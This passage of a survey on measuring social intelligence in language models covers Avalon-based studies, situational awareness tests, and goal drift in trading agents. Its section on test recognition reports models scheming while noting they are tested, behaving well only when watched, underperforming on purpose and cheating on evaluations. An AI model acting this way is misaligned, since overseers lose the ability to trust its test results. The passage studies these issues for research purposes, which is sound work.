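The list has 31 intentions in seven categories: interrogation, defence, confrontation, concealment, deception, persuasion and teamwork. Any player can use some of them, such as supporting the proposed team, while others are limited to particular roles, such as casting suspicion on innocent players, which is for the evil side. Liu and colleagues drafted the list from their own experience of the game, had GPT-3.5 extend it, and had people remove redundant or unreasonable intentions.

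### From one turn to four scores

Suppose a model is playing the Servant in the second round. Players 1 and 3 went on the first quest, which failed, and the leader now wants to send Player 1 again. From the list, the Servant chooses to raise concerns about someone from a failed quest.

**Situational awareness** depends on whether that choice is reasonable. Annotators give the choice a 1 because a quest failed and Player 1 was on it. They would give it a 0 if it contradicted the facts of the game, the player's role or another intention the player had chosen.

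Annotators score **self-regulation** by how well the player carries out the intention, rating the private thoughts and the speech separately from 1 to 5. "I'm loyal and I support this team" gets 1 because it omits the concern. Repeating the intention almost word for word gets 2, and acting on it with a wrong fact gets 3. "Some of these players were on a failed team" gets 4 because it names nobody. A speech that names Player 1 and gives the reason gets 5.

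InterIntent tests **self-awareness** after the game. The model receives a record of the turn, including its own thoughts and speech, and picks which intentions on the list it had.

The **theory of mind** test uses a similar record without the thoughts. The model takes the role of another player, reads the Servant's speech and picks the intentions behind it.

The last two tasks need no annotators, because the answer key is whatever the player chose at the time. This avoids the Magdeburg battery's reliance on self-reports. But the key still depends on the player acting on its choice, and it often did not.

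Liu and colleagues score the last two tasks with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the named intentions that are right. Recall is the share of the right intentions that the reader names. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a player had three intentions and a reader names two, one of them correctly, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40, or 40 on Liu and colleagues' scale of 0 to 100. A reader can't do well by naming everything on the list, because precision would be very low. Even a reader who makes no wrong guesses may score below 100, because the prompt for choosing intentions calls for at least three, while the prompts for summarising and guessing call for two or three. A reader who names two out of three, both correctly, gets 80.

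The results were as follows. In the theory-of-mind row, each model is guessing the intentions of players run by the same model.

| Component | Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Humans, GPT-3.5 games | Humans, GPT-4 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Choose an intention | Judged reasonable | 87.5% | 88.8% | – | – |
| Self-regulation | Follow it | Rated good | 47.5% | 64.8% | – | – |
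| Self-awareness | Summarise one's own | F1 | 69.5 | 83.8 | 75.2 | 83.3 |
| Theory of mind | Guess another's | F1 | 31.7 | 46.9 | 61.3 | 65.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two models performed fairly well on situational awareness and self-awareness but poorly on self-regulation and theory of mind. Both models are now far out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still worth examining because few experiments try to measure all four components together.

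### Choosing an intention and following it

Five master's students in computer science did the annotation. GPT-3.5's games alone produced 6,316 intentions, too many to mark, so Liu and colleagues kept only those that seemed to affect the result. Using five games, they kept an intention if players on one side had chosen it at least twice and won the round more than 70 per cent or less than 30 per cent of the time when they did. This left 16 of the 31 different intentions. Some of the 16 probably qualified by luck. If each round were a coin toss, players who chose an intention in two rounds would have a 50 per cent chance of winning both or losing both, and either result would qualify it.

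To check the marking, all five students annotated the same two files. Liu and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.69 for whether an intention was reasonable, 0.54 for following it in thought and 0.49 for following it in speech. The last two figures treat ratings of 4 and 5 as one group and lower ratings as another. When only a 5 counted as success, they fell to 0.45 and 0.42. Liu and colleagues say this is probably because the students had different ideas of what makes a speech informative. The marks for situational awareness are therefore fairly dependable, and those for self-regulation are less so.

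The 1.3-point difference between the two models on situational awareness is too small to show that either is better. GPT-4's score is based on 350 intentions, which would give it a standard error of about 1.7 points if the intentions were independent. They come from the same five games, so they are not independent, and the true standard error is probably larger.

A larger problem is that a choice passes as long as it is not absurd. Liu and colleagues chose not to judge whether it was a good choice, because that would be subjective, and they list this among the study's limits. But supporting the proposed team is seldom absurd, so a player that paid little attention might still pass most of the time. They report no score for choosing at random, which would show how much of the 88 per cent requires any awareness. The task also leaves out Endsley's third step, anticipating what comes next.

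A harder test of the same ability, also reported in the appendix, is how often a loyal leader proposed a team with no evil players. GPT-3.5 did this 32.1 per cent of the time. A loyal leader who always joins the team and picks the others at random would succeed half the time with a team of two and one time in six with a team of three. GPT-3.5's rate is within that range, even though one of the three loyal roles, Merlin, is told who the evil players are. GPT-4 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time. Its figure comes from only five games, but the gap between the models is wide and does not appear in the situational awareness scores.

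The self-regulation task is close to an ordinary test of following instructions. The model chooses its intentions and is then prompted to follow them, and an annotator would score the speech the same way if someone else had chosen them. The two steps in which the player considers how others will react to its draft, and may change its mind, are the nearest the game comes to self-monitoring as Bandura described it. Liu and colleagues did not score those steps, and they identify this as a gap for later work.

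The rating scale may even penalise good self-regulation. In about 15 per cent of cases, GPT-4 strayed from its chosen intentions while still making sense. Some of these may have been lapses, but others may have been sensible responses to a change in the conversation. GPT-4's advantage in this task is also partly due to its longer, more detailed speeches, because a speech needs specific information to score a 5.

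### Summarising one's own intentions and guessing another's

GPT-4 scored 83.8 when it summarised its own intentions and 46.9 when it guessed those of another player run by GPT-4. It had more information when summarising, because it could read the player's private thoughts and was told the player's role, which it had to infer when guessing. The difference in scores therefore doesn't by itself show that the model knew itself much better than it knew others.

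Players often restate their intentions in their thoughts, because the prompt tells them to follow those intentions when they think. This makes the intentions much easier to guess. In a sample turn that Liu and colleagues showed their human readers, an evil player writes that it needs to raise concerns about Player 3, counter the proposal by suggesting that someone is evil, and defend Player 4. The correct answers are those three intentions, almost word for word. The instructions also tell readers that they needn't go through the context in detail.

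So the self-awareness task is mostly a matter of matching a text to a list, as the human results confirm. Three master's students with no access to GPT-4's internal states read the same kind of record and scored 83.3, half a point below the model. On GPT-3.5's games, the students scored 75.2 and the model scored 69.5. Although the prompt says "your", the model writes its summary after the game from the written record, as any other reader would. A real test of self-awareness would have to look for privileged access, which is knowledge that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

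The theory-of-mind task holds up better, because the human readers give it a fair comparison. Everyone does worse without the private thoughts, but not equally worse:

| Reader and games | With thoughts | Speech only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, GPT-3.5 games | 75.2 | 61.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 games | 69.5 | 31.7 | 37.8 |
| Humans, GPT-4 games | 83.3 | 65.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 games | 83.8 | 46.9 | 36.9 |

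On GPT-4's games, the humans and the model start level and finish 18 points apart. The missing evidence can't explain the gap, since both lacked it. The humans were better at inferring a player's intention from what the player said, and this is the study's best evidence about a social ability. The comparison is not quite clean, because humans and models worked from different instructions and GPT-3.5 in particular had trouble with long texts. Its score fell to 24.9 on GPT-4's wordier games, while the humans' score rose slightly.

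Liu and colleagues also had the models guess across games. GPT-4 scored 46.9 on players run by GPT-4 and 45.7 on players run by GPT-3.5, so there was little sign that models guess better about players run by the same model.

Flaws in the players' speeches affect the scores on both tasks. If a player chooses to question the leader and then talks about something else, a reader who understands the speech perfectly will still get the intention wrong, because the answer key records what the player chose. Annotators rated fewer than half of GPT-3.5's responses as good, so this must have happened often, and it probably lowers the human scores too. One model's theory-of-mind score thus depends partly on another player's self-regulation. A simple remedy would be to count only turns in which annotators agreed that the speaker had followed the intention, but Liu and colleagues do not break the results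 down that way.

### Whether the four scores go together

InterIntent scores four components in one experiment, so it should be able to show how they are related, but neither the paper nor its appendices report any correlation among them. A correlation across models would not have been useful, because there were only two models and any two points lie on a straight line. Correlations across turns or games could have shown, for example, whether players who choose sensible intentions in a game also guess other players' intentions well.

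Correlations between the four scores would have been hard to interpret without a second method of the kind Campbell and Fiske called for. The scores share the same game, the same list of intentions and largely the same speeches, so a high correlation could just reflect the ability to keep track of a long text. A low correlation would be just as hard to interpret, because the tasks use different scales and different samples. The first two tasks cover only the sixteen shortlisted intentions.

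Liu and colleagues also report a link with winning, which they call a "strong correlation" in their introduction, but their evidence is weaker than that. It covers only the choosing and following of intentions in GPT-3.5's games, and it compares the two sides without giving a correlation coefficient. For each game or quest, they divide a side's total successful intentions by its number of players, then count how often the loyal side has the higher average.

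Dividing the number of reasonable intentions by the number of players, rather than by the number of intentions, can give the higher score to the side with the lower success rate. Suppose the three loyal players have 12 shortlisted intentions, of which 9 are reasonable, and the two evil players have 5, all reasonable. The loyal side gets 9 ÷ 3 = 3 and the evil side gets 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. The loyal side scores higher because it had more intentions to count, even though its success rate is 75 per cent and the evil side's is 100 per cent.

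Loyal players generally outscored evil ones, even in games they lost, and they lost 82 per cent of GPT-3.5's games. Their lead was larger in the games they won, and Liu and colleagues infer that loyal players have to do much better than their opponents to win because they know less. That could be right, since the game is lopsided, and the Assassin found Merlin in 41.7 per cent of the games where it got to guess. But the higher-scoring side usually lost, so the scores do not predict winning in any simple way.

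Some mistakes helped the player's own side. A loyal player might accuse an evil player for a false reason, and the others would go along with it. Such a speech scores 3 out of 5 on the annotators' scale, even though it gets the loyal side the result it wanted.

### Why researchers keep using games

A game is useful partly because players have to act as well as understand. *AvalonBench*, a test environment from 2023, uses Avalon because its players must "deceive, deduce, and negotiate" as the game changes around them. The assigned roles also give researchers a right answer about who is lying, which they would not have in an office or a family. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of models that play Avalon repeatedly, points out that because the roles are known, a researcher can measure exactly how often players detect deception.

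The drawback of using a game is that it also tests the other skills needed to play. Liu and colleagues tried two small open models made by Meta. LLaMA-2 could not produce its answers in the required format, and LLaMA-3.1 lost the format after a few turns, so neither has a score for social intelligence. A similar problem appeared on a much larger scale in *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition in which 944 agents played four games that require reading opponents, cooperating and deceiving. Brittle rule-following was a major bottleneck, and an agent that makes illegal moves will lose to one that doesn't, even if it understands people better.

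Winning is also a poor substitute for a direct measure of understanding. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu had nine models play 90,720 games in which three of four players share a secret word, the fourth has a related word, and everyone votes on who the odd one out is. Models that were better at spotting the impostor tended to do better overall, with a correlation of about 0.61, but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.17). A player's position in the network of votes was much more closely tied to its influence. To find out whether agents really deceive or win by other means, Mirakhor (2026) uses a benchmark based on the game Among Us, covering 21 families of models and more than 8,700 games. The agents state their beliefs at fixed points during the discussions, and Mirakhor derives eight separate measures from their answers, covering detection, deception, influence and grounding.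 This is better than inferring everything from who won, and Mirakhor asks about beliefs during the game, whereas Liu and colleagues asked about intentions afterwards.

Models have improved a great deal at these games since 2024. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had current models play Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Avalon with more roles and a murder every night. Patel describes some teams of models running elaborate joint bluffs and other teams reasoning their way through them, though the models were still limited at long-range strategy.

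Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues found in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* that the largest reasoning models played Avalon well but needed a great deal of computation for each answer. Smaller models trained to imitate them did much worse. The researchers therefore used a separate probabilistic model to work out each player's role and kept the language model for handling language. If a probability calculation can do this, then much of the deduction in Avalon consists of keeping careful track of evidence, and people who are good at it need not be good at reading a friend's mood.

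*InMind* (2025) used Avalon to test whether 11 models could pick up an individual player's style of reasoning and apply it. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o, often relied on surface features of the wording.

The most detailed recent results come from *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which removed Merlin and the other special roles, leaving three good players and two evil ones. One good player is the Investigator, who has to name both evil players. Picking two of the other four at random would succeed one time in six, or about four times in 25 games. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18 of 25, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. With so few games, the order of neighbouring models could easily change. Naming evil players is also a different task from guessing intentions, so these results can't show whether models have closed the gap with human readers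 that Liu and colleagues found.

The Investigator can sometimes identify an evil player without any insight into minds. In 85 of the 250 games that Saad and colleagues built, the Investigator goes on a two-player quest that fails. The Investigator knows that it did not cause the failure, so its partner must be evil. But the quest results alone are enough to identify both evil players in only 12 games, so most of the evidence has to come from the discussion. Language models wrote that discussion, following assigned tactics such as half-truths and false accusations. Some of the evil players had instructions to be clumsy and contradict themselves, so they may be much easier to spot than a person who badly wants to be believed.

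Saad and colleagues checked this with 20 games played by people, taken from *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* by Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues. These games have six players, so a random guess is right one time in ten. They tried the detector, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, with two prompts. Both required it to reason about the players, and the second also required it to label each speaker's tactic. Before any training, the extra labelling raised its successes from 6 to 12 of 25 on the artificial games but lowered them from 8 to 4 of 20 on the human games. The numbers are small, but this reversal makes it unlikely that either score simply measures the model's theory of mind.

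Training produced a similar split between the artificial and human games. The best trained version matched Claude Opus 5.5 on the artificial games, with 18 of 25, but named both evil players in only 7 of the 20 human games, one fewer than the untrained model with the simpler prompt. Training did make the model better at suspecting the right people over all rounds of the human games, raising its F1 from 0.43 to 0.58 with the same prompt.

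## Situational awareness: from pilots in simulators to language models

InterIntent took its definition of situational awareness from Endsley, but it scored only whether a player's choice of intention was reasonable. In Endsley's more direct test, an experimenter stops a flight simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks the pilot what is going on. AI safety researchers use the same name for tests of whether a language model knows what it is and can tell that someone is testing it. A high score on one kind of test gives little reason to expect a high score on the other.

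### Freezing the simulator

Air traffic control illustrates Endsley's three levels. Suppose a controller has two aircraft on the screen. Knowing their headings and speeds, and that both are at 31,000 feet, is Level 1, perception. A controller can have all this information and still fail to prevent a collision. Realising that their paths cross is Level 2, comprehension. Expecting them to come dangerously close in three minutes is Level 3, projection.

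Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), has questions at all three levels. Endsley describes the procedure in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference. Researchers first work out everything the operator needs to know and turn it into questions. They then freeze the simulation at random moments and ask the operator a random selection of the questions. The randomness matters because pilots who expected questions about fuel would watch the fuel gauge and might neglect something else.

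The simulator's records supply most of the correct answers, and an expert observer judges the rest. Few tests of social intelligence have such a good answer key. An answer counts as correct if it is close enough, such as within 10 miles per hour of the true speed.

The stops might themselves change how people fly. To test this, Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no stop. In another third, they expected a possible stop but none came, and in the rest they expected one and it happened. The numbers of enemy aircraft shot down and of pilots lost did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Endsley concluded that neither a stop nor the expectation of one affects performance, but six pilots are too few to show that. The analysis also counted differences between pilots as random error, which makes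 a real effect harder to detect.

SAGAT still has a better record than most of its rivals. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, covered 38 tools and found little evidence that most of them are valid. Questioning techniques, SAGAT in particular, had the most extensive evidence.

### How well the scores predict performance

Endsley treats the link between awareness and performance as probabilistic. A disoriented pilot is more likely to crash at low altitude than at high altitude, and a fighter pilot who has lost track of an opponent may survive if the opponent is equally lost. Good awareness doesn't guarantee good decisions. Endsley cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6 per cent of cases involved poor decisions by crews who seemed to understand the situation. The correlation between awareness and performance should therefore be well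 below 1, but researchers disagree about how far below.

The highest estimate comes from Endsley's own review of 243 studies. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a defence of the field, reports that 89 per cent of the reviewed studies with objective measures found that these measures predicted performance, and that the average correlation was 0.46.

That estimate is almost certainly too high. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. They went back to 38 of the papers, which reported 241 correlations, and found that Endsley's method left out just over half of these correlations. The average of all 241 was 0.29.

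The 89 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because Endsley counted a paper as fully predictive if at least one correlation was significant. A typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each one has a 41 per cent chance of being significant in a study of that size. If the three are independent, even a predictor this weak would pass Endsley's test in about 79 per cent of such papers (1 − 0.59³).

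In a larger analysis, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) combined 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers and got an average of 0.26. This means the two share about 7 per cent of their variation, against 21 per cent for Endsley's 0.46. Individual correlations could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. A more recent analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderately positive.

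Endsley's defenders object that averages like these mix relevant comparisons with irrelevant ones. This is a fair objection, since a controller's knowledge of altitudes should predict near misses better than it predicts how quickly the controller answers the radio. But researchers have to decide which comparisons are relevant before they see the results. Endsley's review selected comparisons by their statistical significance, which almost guaranteed a high average.

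### Whether the concept is circular

Fighter pilots first used "situation awareness" to describe what was hard about air combat. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description but warned against treating it as a cause. An investigator might find that a pilot missed a threat, call this a loss of situational awareness, and then give that loss as the reason the pilot missed the threat. Flach compared this reasoning to an old theory that used a substance called caloric to explain why some things are hotter than others.

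Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a similar charge in *Human factors and folk models*. According to *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), they called situational awareness a commonsense explanation that gives no useful account of how a failure arose. Dekker later added that the concept encourages people to blame the operator and ignore faults in the system. Endsley replied that it is a distinct construct that helps designers find what to improve, and that using it doesn't imply blaming anyone. In a separate review of the criticisms, Endsley attributed them to misunderstandings of the model.

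The critics are right about accident reports, where the only evidence of poor awareness is often the accident itself. Their objection mostly doesn't apply to SAGAT, which measures what pilots know separately from how well they fly. A pilot can score badly and fly well, or the reverse, so the claim that awareness helps performance is testable. Correlations of 0.26 to 0.29 give it modest support, but they don't show that awareness is the cause, because a pilot's general skill may explain both.

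### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, a test of whether a language model knows what it is, whether someone is testing it and what it can affect. It has seven categories. One covers facts about the model, such as its name and its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). Others cover introspection and the recognition of its own writing. In the category called Stages, the model reads short extracts and decides whether they come from a test or from real use. Some invented questions give the flavour:

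- How many parameters do you have?
- Which of these two paragraphs did you write?
- Did this message come from a user or from a benchmark?
- Can you delete a file on the user's computer right now?

The early results are now out of date. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that even Claude 3 Opus, then among the best models, reached only about two-thirds of the maximum score when asked about itself. Laine and colleagues also included a human baseline, but it is hard to interpret for some of the questions. People have no parameters, for example, so they can answer a question about their parameters only by playing the part of a model. The comparison is fairer for Stages, where people and models can judge the same extracts.

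SAGAT and the dataset both use the term "situational awareness" but have little else in common. SAGAT asks mostly about the outside world, and the right answers change from minute to minute, whereas the dataset asks about things like a model's parameter count, which is the same in every conversation. A model could know everything about itself and still lose track of which of three people in a conversation is angry. Stages comes closest to Endsley's idea because the model has to notice cues and work out what they mean, but it doesn't have to predict what happens next.

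The dataset also overlaps with self-awareness by definition, since Li, Shi and colleagues class three of its categories (facts, introspection and self-recognition) as partial tests of self-awareness. Its total score would therefore correlate with scores on a self-awareness test even if knowing one's surroundings were unrelated to knowing oneself.

Li, Shi and colleagues suggest limiting situational awareness to information that isn't tied to any one agent or social group. This would remove most of the overlap, but also nearly everything social. It is also hard to reconcile with their decision to count test recognition as situational awareness, because whether a conversation is a test depends on what somebody intends to do with it.

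### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Most later research has addressed the question in Stages. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. It was still below a simple human baseline, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes.

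In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. The share of "test" answers was the transcript's score. The twelve models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so current models are probably even better.

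The scores depend partly on things other than the model's ability. Every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Which model had written the replies accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores on real conversations, a clear case of Campbell and Fiske's method variance. In some cases the wording of the question mattered even more. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the request, but nearly always did when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers can be right, since a benchmark can consist of real tasks. But a researcher who asked only one of these questions would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one it was.

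Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows that it can recognise a test, but not that it would notice unprompted. Some models raise the subject themselves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

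The developer of a model called Beam compares how often the model mentions being tested in safety tests with how often it does so in real use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rates were similar except on tests designed to trick the model past its safeguards. However, a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so its silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

Researchers can also look for situational awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested had at least one layer whose activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But test questions are often tidier than what people type, so the activity may reflect the style of the text rather than recognition of a test.

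### What a social version would have to isolate

Researchers could adapt Endsley's method to measure awareness of a social situation, which neither SAGAT nor the dataset does. For example, they could show viewers a video of a family at a restaurant for a grandmother's eightieth birthday. Before she arrives, Tom tells his sister and father that he has dropped out of university. His uncle comes in a minute later, then his grandmother sits down, and the experimenter stops the video. A viewer who understands the situation should know who is at the table, who has heard Tom's news and what the dinner is for.

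Of the three, tracking who has heard the news is the hardest to test cleanly because it is so close to theory of mind. Answering "Who was at the table when Tom spoke?" takes only a correct record of events, which is state tracking, while answering "What would his grandmother say if someone asked how Tom's studies were going?" also takes an inference about what she believes. One way to separate the two is to ask who would appear in a photograph taken as Tom spoke. The answer is the same as for who heard him, but finding it requires no reasoning about beliefs. A later experiment on theory of mind separates the two in a similar way.

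Researchers could test whether people understand the occasion by changing only the event and keeping the speaker, the listener and the words the same. For example, "You haven't changed a bit" would be a kind remark at a school reunion but a serious criticism at a disciplinary hearing.

Endsley's third level, anticipating what comes next, is harder to separate from theory of mind, because among people it nearly always means predicting what someone will do. A cleaner test would ask only how an occasion usually goes, such as whether the cake comes before or after the speeches.

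Blanking the screen would also cause a problem, because viewers who had to answer from memory might score well just by having a good memory, as the Magdeburg results on social memory suggest. Leaving a transcript in view would reduce this problem. A language model normally has the transcript in its context, so the same questions would mostly test reading.

Researchers would also have to decide what to ask. Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote Sarter and Woods, who thought it futile to list the most important contents of situational awareness because their significance depends on context. At the birthday dinner, the waiter needs to know who ordered the fish, while Tom's sister needs to know who mustn't hear about the university. Endsley's practice of working out what each operator needs to know would help, but researchers would have to repeat it for each role.

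### How recognising a test distorts the other scores

If a model can tell that it is in a test, its scores for self-regulation, self-awareness and theory of mind may not reflect how it behaves elsewhere. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. It may also underperform on purpose, or use what it knows about the test to cheat.

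Tests of self-regulation are the most vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested, since a model that follows its instructions only when watched would look very disciplined. In a test of self-awareness, if a model correctly reports that it sometimes cuts corners, but then recognises the test and cuts none, a scorer would mark its accurate report as wrong. In a test of theory of mind, a model might recognise a well-known puzzle and give the expected answer without working out what anyone believes.

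Recognising tests could also make separate abilities look related. Suppose that two models, A and B, both keep to their goals in 70 per cent of ordinary tasks and correctly answer 70 per cent of unfamiliar questions about beliefs. Model A recognises both tests and scores 90 per cent on each, while Model B recognises neither and scores 70 per cent. Across many models like these, scores on the two tests would correlate strongly, and factor analysis might produce an apparent general factor of social intelligence that reflected skill at recognising tests.

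Recognizing a test is partly a social skill. One question in *EvalDetectBench* is whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like, and answering it involves judging what another person knows. Removing all the effects of test recognition from a theory-of-mind score might therefore remove some of the ability that the score should measure.

It remains unclear how much this distorts results in practice, because a model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they had reason to think they were being observed and when they didn't. The difference was above 1 per cent in only five models. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that models' stated awareness of being tested has limited effect on what they do. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability*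 reports that models sometimes took fewer covert actions when they reasoned openly about being in a test, and that removing this reasoning could increase covert actions. These studies are about compliance and deception, so the effect on tests of self-knowledge or false-belief understanding could be larger or smaller.

Researchers could find out by giving models two versions of the same social test, one that is obviously a test and one that reads like ordinary use, and separately checking how often models recognise each as a test. They could also compare test results with real conversations, as Beam's developer does with remarks about being tested. This comparison would work better for self-regulation than for theory of mind, because a transcript often shows that a model broke an instruction but usually doesn't record what the people in the conversation believed.

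## Self-regulation: holding to a goal, alone and among others

People who describe themselves as self-controlled do hardly any better than others on laboratory tests of self-control. Tests of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) give similarly inconsistent results. An agent may keep to its goal under heavy pressure and then drop it after reading what another agent did. A person or agent with a low score may have been unable or unwilling to keep to the goal, may have forgotten it, or may have been obeying somebody else.

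### How poorly the measures agree

Duckworth and Kern (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures*, combined results from 282 samples, with 33,564 people in all, who had taken at least two measures of self-control. Some measures were executive-function tasks, which are short tests of deliberate control. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink and ignore the word it spells. Others were delay tasks, in which people choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. The rest were questionnaires, filled in by the person or by someone who knew the person, such as a parent. These were the average correlations between different measures:

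| | Executive-function tasks | Delay tasks | Self-report | Report by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive-function tasks** | 0.15 | | | |
| **Delay tasks** | 0.11 | 0.21 | | |
| **Self-report** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | |
| **Report by others** | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Executive-function tasks and self-reports share about 1 per cent of their variation. The tasks also correlate only weakly with one another, so they don't form a single good measure to set against the questionnaires. The correlation of 0.48 between self-reports and reports by others is the most encouraging result, because one person's answering habits can't produce it. But a parent's opinion may come partly from what the child says, and the questions on the two questionnaires often overlap.

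Duckworth and Kern concluded that self-control is a coherent quality with several dimensions. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*. They gave the same 522 adults 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, and found that neither set of scores could predict the other. They also tried to predict how much people drank and smoked, their weight, their mental health and their income. On average, questionnaires explained 10 per cent of the variation in these outcomes, and tasks explained 1 per cent.

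That last comparison is somewhat biased against the tasks, because people reported the outcomes themselves. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that someone may say they are impulsive because they know they drink heavily. Their questionnaire answers would then reflect their drinking rather than predict it.

### Ability and willingness

Part of the disagreement comes from unreliable tasks. When 150 of Eisenberg's participants repeated all the measures, the average reliability was 0.80 for questionnaire scores and only 0.45 for task scores. One reason, according to *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026), is that researchers designed many of these tasks to produce a strong effect across conditions, at the expense of differences between people. In the Stroop task, for example, nearly everyone slows down when the word "red" appears in blue ink, so the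 task is good for studying attention but bad for ranking people.

Unreliability can't explain most of the gap, though. Correcting Duckworth and Kern's 0.10 for reliabilities like these would raise it only to about 0.2. Eisenberg and colleagues also combined the task scores into five factors that were very stable over time, yet these factors explained only 1 per cent of the outcomes. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?*, a review of the evidence, also attributes the gap to more than poor measurement, since ratings and tasks seem to assess different aspects of control.

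One such difference, which Weis and Süß drew for social intelligence, is between the best a person can do, measured by tasks, and typical behaviour, measured by questionnaires. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* cites the same explanation for self-control. A laboratory task is short and there is little else to do, so most people try. A man might do very well on it and still spend the evening on his phone when he has a report due in the morning. He can control his attention but isn't willing to that evening, and questionnaires cover this kind of everyday behaviour.

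If this explanation is right, a task with real temptations should agree better with questionnaires. *Decomposing Self-Control* describes a task in which people pursued a goal despite temptation, unpleasantness and distraction. Scores on this task correlated 0.19 with self-reported self-control, mainly because of the temptation part, while conventional tasks showed no significant relation. The difference is in the expected direction, but a correlation of 0.19 means that the two measures share less than 4 per cent of their variation.

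Tasks and questionnaires also tend to differ in whose goal they involve. Someone naming ink colours pursues the experimenter's goal for a few minutes, while a questionnaire about self-discipline is mostly about the person's own plans. When an AI agent is tested, the goal nearly always comes from somebody else.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made an agent the portfolio manager of a fictional firm and gave it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The goal was in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent bought and sold shares while news stories and emails pushed it towards the other goal. An email might contain a complaint that pensioners were losing money, but no message directly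 ordered the agent to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run with a run without pressure. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into goal-consistent shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Four models, now long outdated, scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt, including "your one and only goal is to maximize profits", nearly removed the drift. These sentences can't have made the models better at trading, so most of the earlier drift wasn't due to inability. It may not have been due to unwillingness either, because the longer prompt also told the agent to ignore emissions completely. Without that line, an agent could reasonably have thought it should give them some weight.

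In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to the emissions goal, then notice when the fund had reached a set size and switch to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed hardly any drift after 64. Agents failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

Distance from the instruction was not the main cause of the drift, although the goal was by then tens of thousands of words back and could plausibly have been forgotten. When Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or part of a word), nearly all the drift scores were much lower.

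They then replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings to test whether the agents were copying the pattern of those replies. Drift rose with the number of strings, which they took as suggestive evidence of copying. The result is hard to interpret because an agent that answers in gibberish can't trade, so it automatically gets the maximum drift score even if its goal hasn't changed.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

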